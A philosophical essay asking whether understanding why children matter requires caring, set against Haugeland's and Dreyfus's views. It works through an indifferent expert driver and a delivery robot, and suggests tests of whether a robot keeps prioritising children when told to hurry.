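John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing programs meant to understand stories. He thought a reader has to care about guilt or self-respect to follow a story about them, and that only someone who cares about their own life as a whole can do that. Dreyfus similarly thought that having needs and a vulnerable body makes some features of a situation stand out as relevant. On this view, someone who really grasps why children matter must be moved by it.

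Van Duijn and colleagues observe that today's software agents have nothing physical at stake, since they can't die or hurt themselves in any meaningful sense. Engineers could train the delivery robot to avoid damage to its own bodywork, but that would give it the wrong kind of stake. Hitting a concrete bollard would damage the robot more than hitting a toddler would, so a robot that cared only about itself would be more careful around bollards. The robot would need to care about the child, and it isn't obvious that it would have to care about itself first.

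Understanding also may not require caring. An expert driver could be completely indifferent to children and slow near them only because a collision would cost him money. He could still tell which child is about to run, know what injuries to expect at each speed and teach other drivers to anticipate both. He would seem to understand the danger better than most parents do. If he hit a child through carelessness, we would blame him severely, partly because he knew what could happen.

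A defender of Haugeland can reply that the driver understands the risk but not its importance. The driver knows that other people think children matter, much as an atheist may know which days are holy. When he says that hurting a child is terrible, he means only that people call it terrible. The philosopher R. M. Hare described this as using a value word in inverted commas.

The difference can affect how he drives. Suppose he gains 50p by not slowing down on a street and expects a collision to cost him £1,000. He will slow only if the chance of a collision is greater than 1 in 2,000. If a customer then offers him £5 to hurry, he will accept a chance of up to 1 in 200. He will take ten times the risk, although a collision would be just as bad for the children as before.

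But the driver may know that £5 doesn't justify this. Even people who normally care can recognise a good reason without being moved by it. A father with severe depression may know why his daughter's fear matters and feel nothing about it. It would be strange to say that he stopped understanding when he became ill and started again when he recovered. Haugeland's defender could require only that a person has cared at some time, but that would make the requirement about the person's history rather than about being moved now.

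The distinction between risk and importance is still useful, because someone can know how likely a collision is without knowing how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent it. The indifferent driver can know both, and could explain them to a pupil. He lacks the commitment to act on what he knows, which seems closer to a failure of character than of understanding.

Engineers could test for some of this commitment in a robot by changing the pressure on it to hurry while keeping the street the same. They could tell it the parcel was late, or set a faster speed in the prompt, as users of π0.7 can. If it hurried along empty pavements but stayed just as careful near children and parked vans, its driving would give children the right kind of priority. A simple speed limiter could pass that test, so they would also need cases like the falling toddler, in which protecting the child requires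 going faster and abandoning the delivery. A future robot could pass all of these tests. But if caring also means feeling concern for the child, the requirement again depends on experience, for which there is no agreed test.
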